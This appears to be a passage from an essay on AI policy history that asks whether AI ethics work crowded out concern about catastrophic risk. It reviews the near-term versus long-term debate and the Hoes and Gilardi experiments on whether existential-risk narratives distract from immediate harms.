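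The ethics work could have crowded out concern about catastrophe more subtly, by teaching the public that AI risk meant biased software and so keeping demand low. This is hard to rule out, but it seems doubtful that a campaign about catastrophe would have found an audience in 2021 anyway. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people. Existential risk did worst in every demographic group, and messages about jobs and children did best, even though the test came three years after ChatGPT, when the models were far more impressive than in 2021.

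The ethics work more clearly affected how officials thought than how much time they had. In June 2024 Prabhakar still told Hendrix that safety is "very application-specific", because a model that gives medical advice raises different questions from one that suggests ideas for poems. That is true of wrong answers, but much less so of dangerous abilities, which a model has in every product.

### The quarrel over near-term and long-term concerns

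Researchers were arguing over whether AI ethics competes with work on catastrophic risk well before ChatGPT. In 2019, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, both then at Cambridge, described "two seemingly separate communities" of researchers and called for connecting the two subjects. They contrasted immediate challenges, where the people involved and the limits of the problem are fairly clear, with longer-term concerns that are less certain.

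Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, thought the labels themselves did harm, because people used them for four different things:

- **Capabilities:** whether the worry is about today's AI or something much more advanced
- **Impacts:** whether the effects come soon or far in the future
- **Certainty:** whether the problem is well understood or speculative
- **Extremity:** whether to give priority to the largest harms

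Today's technology can have long-term effects, as when a hiring program shuts a group of people out of good jobs for a generation. Prunkl and Whittlestone also warned that dividing concerns into near-term and long-term leads researchers to neglect what lies in between. They wrote that AI could become more advanced in many ways before it came anywhere near superintelligence, and that somebody needed to ask what problems those advances would bring. They presented the paper in February 2020, three months before OpenAI described GPT-3.

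GPT-3 was too broad for people who studied credit scoring and too weak for people who worried about superintelligence, so both groups could easily treat it as somebody else's subject. This explains the gap in Washington's attention to general-purpose models better than the idea that ethics work crowded them out. The EU's expert group had made a similar split in 2018, between products already on sale and conscious machines.

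Stix and Maas took up the call for a bridge in 2021. They worried that if researchers treated policymakers' attention as a "zero-sum good", in which one side's gain is the other's loss, officials might see them as rival interest groups instead of experts. Their example was nanotechnology, where a public dispute in 2003 between the engineer Eric Drexler and the chemist Richard Smalley reduced a complicated field to a caricature. They called cooperating without settling the disagreement an "incompletely theorized agreement", a term from constitutional law. The companies' promises of July 2023 look like an agreement of this kind, because someone who cared about discrimination and someone who cared about biological weapons could both want outsiders to test the models.

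Others argued that the two sets of harms are linked, whatever researchers do. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that today's systems can worsen other threats to humanity. For example, a pandemic might kill more people if recommendation algorithms had made them distrust health officials. The paper describes possible mechanisms like this but leaves estimates of their likelihood to later work.

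After ChatGPT's release the argument got angrier, and most of the accusations were that talk of catastrophic risk took attention away from present harms. In June 2023 a *Nature* editorial called for people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI posed risks today. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee thought that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, but that catastrophic risks could not be ruled out. *Big bang, low bar* answers the *Nature* editorial with the risk-management principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it.

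In July 2023, after leaving the White House, Nelson published an editorial in *Science* with the philosopher Seth Lazar, "AI safety on whose terms?". They accepted that advanced AI could be dangerous, but argued that technical research alone could not deal with it, and that safety work also had to cover the people and institutions around a model. They also objected that companies were paying for this research while cutting the teams that dealt with present harms. A year later Buchanan described "sociotechnical questions", about how humans and machines interact, as part of the US AI Safety Institute's job. Nelson was the person most closely associated with the Blueprint, and she turned to advanced models within a year of publishing it, which is a small piece of evidence that attention was not permanently divided between the two subjects.

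Some critics say ethics work delayed policy on catastrophic risk, and others say talk of catastrophe hurts ethics work. Both could be right, for different years. But both claims depend on the supply of attention being fixed, so evidence that it is not would weaken them.

### An experiment on 10,800 people

The most direct evidence comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments run in 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. No one took part in more than one experiment.

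Hoes and Gilardi assigned the participants to four groups. One group read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another read five about immediate harms, a third read five about benefits, and the control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ only in content. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, or how large their impact would be.

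The table gives the average change in ratings among people who read the existential headlines. "Not significant" means the result did not pass the significance test after a correction for the large number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four would pass the usual 5% test by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

| Rating | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
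|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | +0.28 on a 5-point scale | | +0.25 on a 5-point scale; +0.31 on a 10-point scale (not significant) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | +0.18 on a 5-point scale | | +0.12 on a 5-point scale and +0.14 on a 10-point scale (neither significant) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | | +0.36 on a 10-point scale (not significant) | +0.07 on a 10-point scale (not significant) |
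| Impact of immediate harm | | −0.42 on a 10-point scale (just short of significant) | +0.11 on a 10-point scale (not significant) |

The headlines made people slightly more worried about existential harm. The rise of 0.28 is equivalent to about one reader in four moving up a whole point. The headlines did not consistently make people less worried about immediate harm. The only sign of distraction was a fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, which did not recur in the larger third experiment. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

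The experiments support what Hoes told the University of Zurich, that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems. The forum post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further than the experiments support by treating the distraction claim as simply false.

These findings cannot settle what happened in governments before 2023. Survey respondents can rate two harms as equally serious, but a committee chair with time for one hearing has to choose between them. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some people to rank harms, which forces a choice, but the effects they report in the article are for ratings. Their participants also read five headlines once, while officials spent four years writing and defending documents on fairness. The control group read nothing, so part of any change could come from reading about AI at all, whatever the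 headlines said.

The experiments tested whether talk of catastrophe lowers concern about immediate harms. Critics of the ethics work allege the reverse, that talk of bias lowers concern about catastrophe. One of the four groups read only about immediate harms, so the experiments could have shown such an effect, but the article reports no result for it. Hoes and Gilardi have put their data and code in a public archive, so anyone could check.

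### The missing study of officials

A study of how officials divided their time would be more useful than another survey of the public, but none seems to exist yet. In September 2026, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cited the Hoes and Gilardi result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but still listed agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulatory attention as open questions. The same review cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can obscure documented harms.

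Counting hearings, staff and budget lines from 2018 to 2022 probably wouldn't show whether ethics work displaced work on frontier models, because there was too little frontier work in those years for a drop to be visible. Comparing agencies is more promising. If ethics work crowded out attention to general-purpose models, the agencies that did the most of it should have been the slowest to respond to ChatGPT. NIST had done as much ethics work as any American agency, and it announced a working group on generative AI within seven months of ChatGPT's release.
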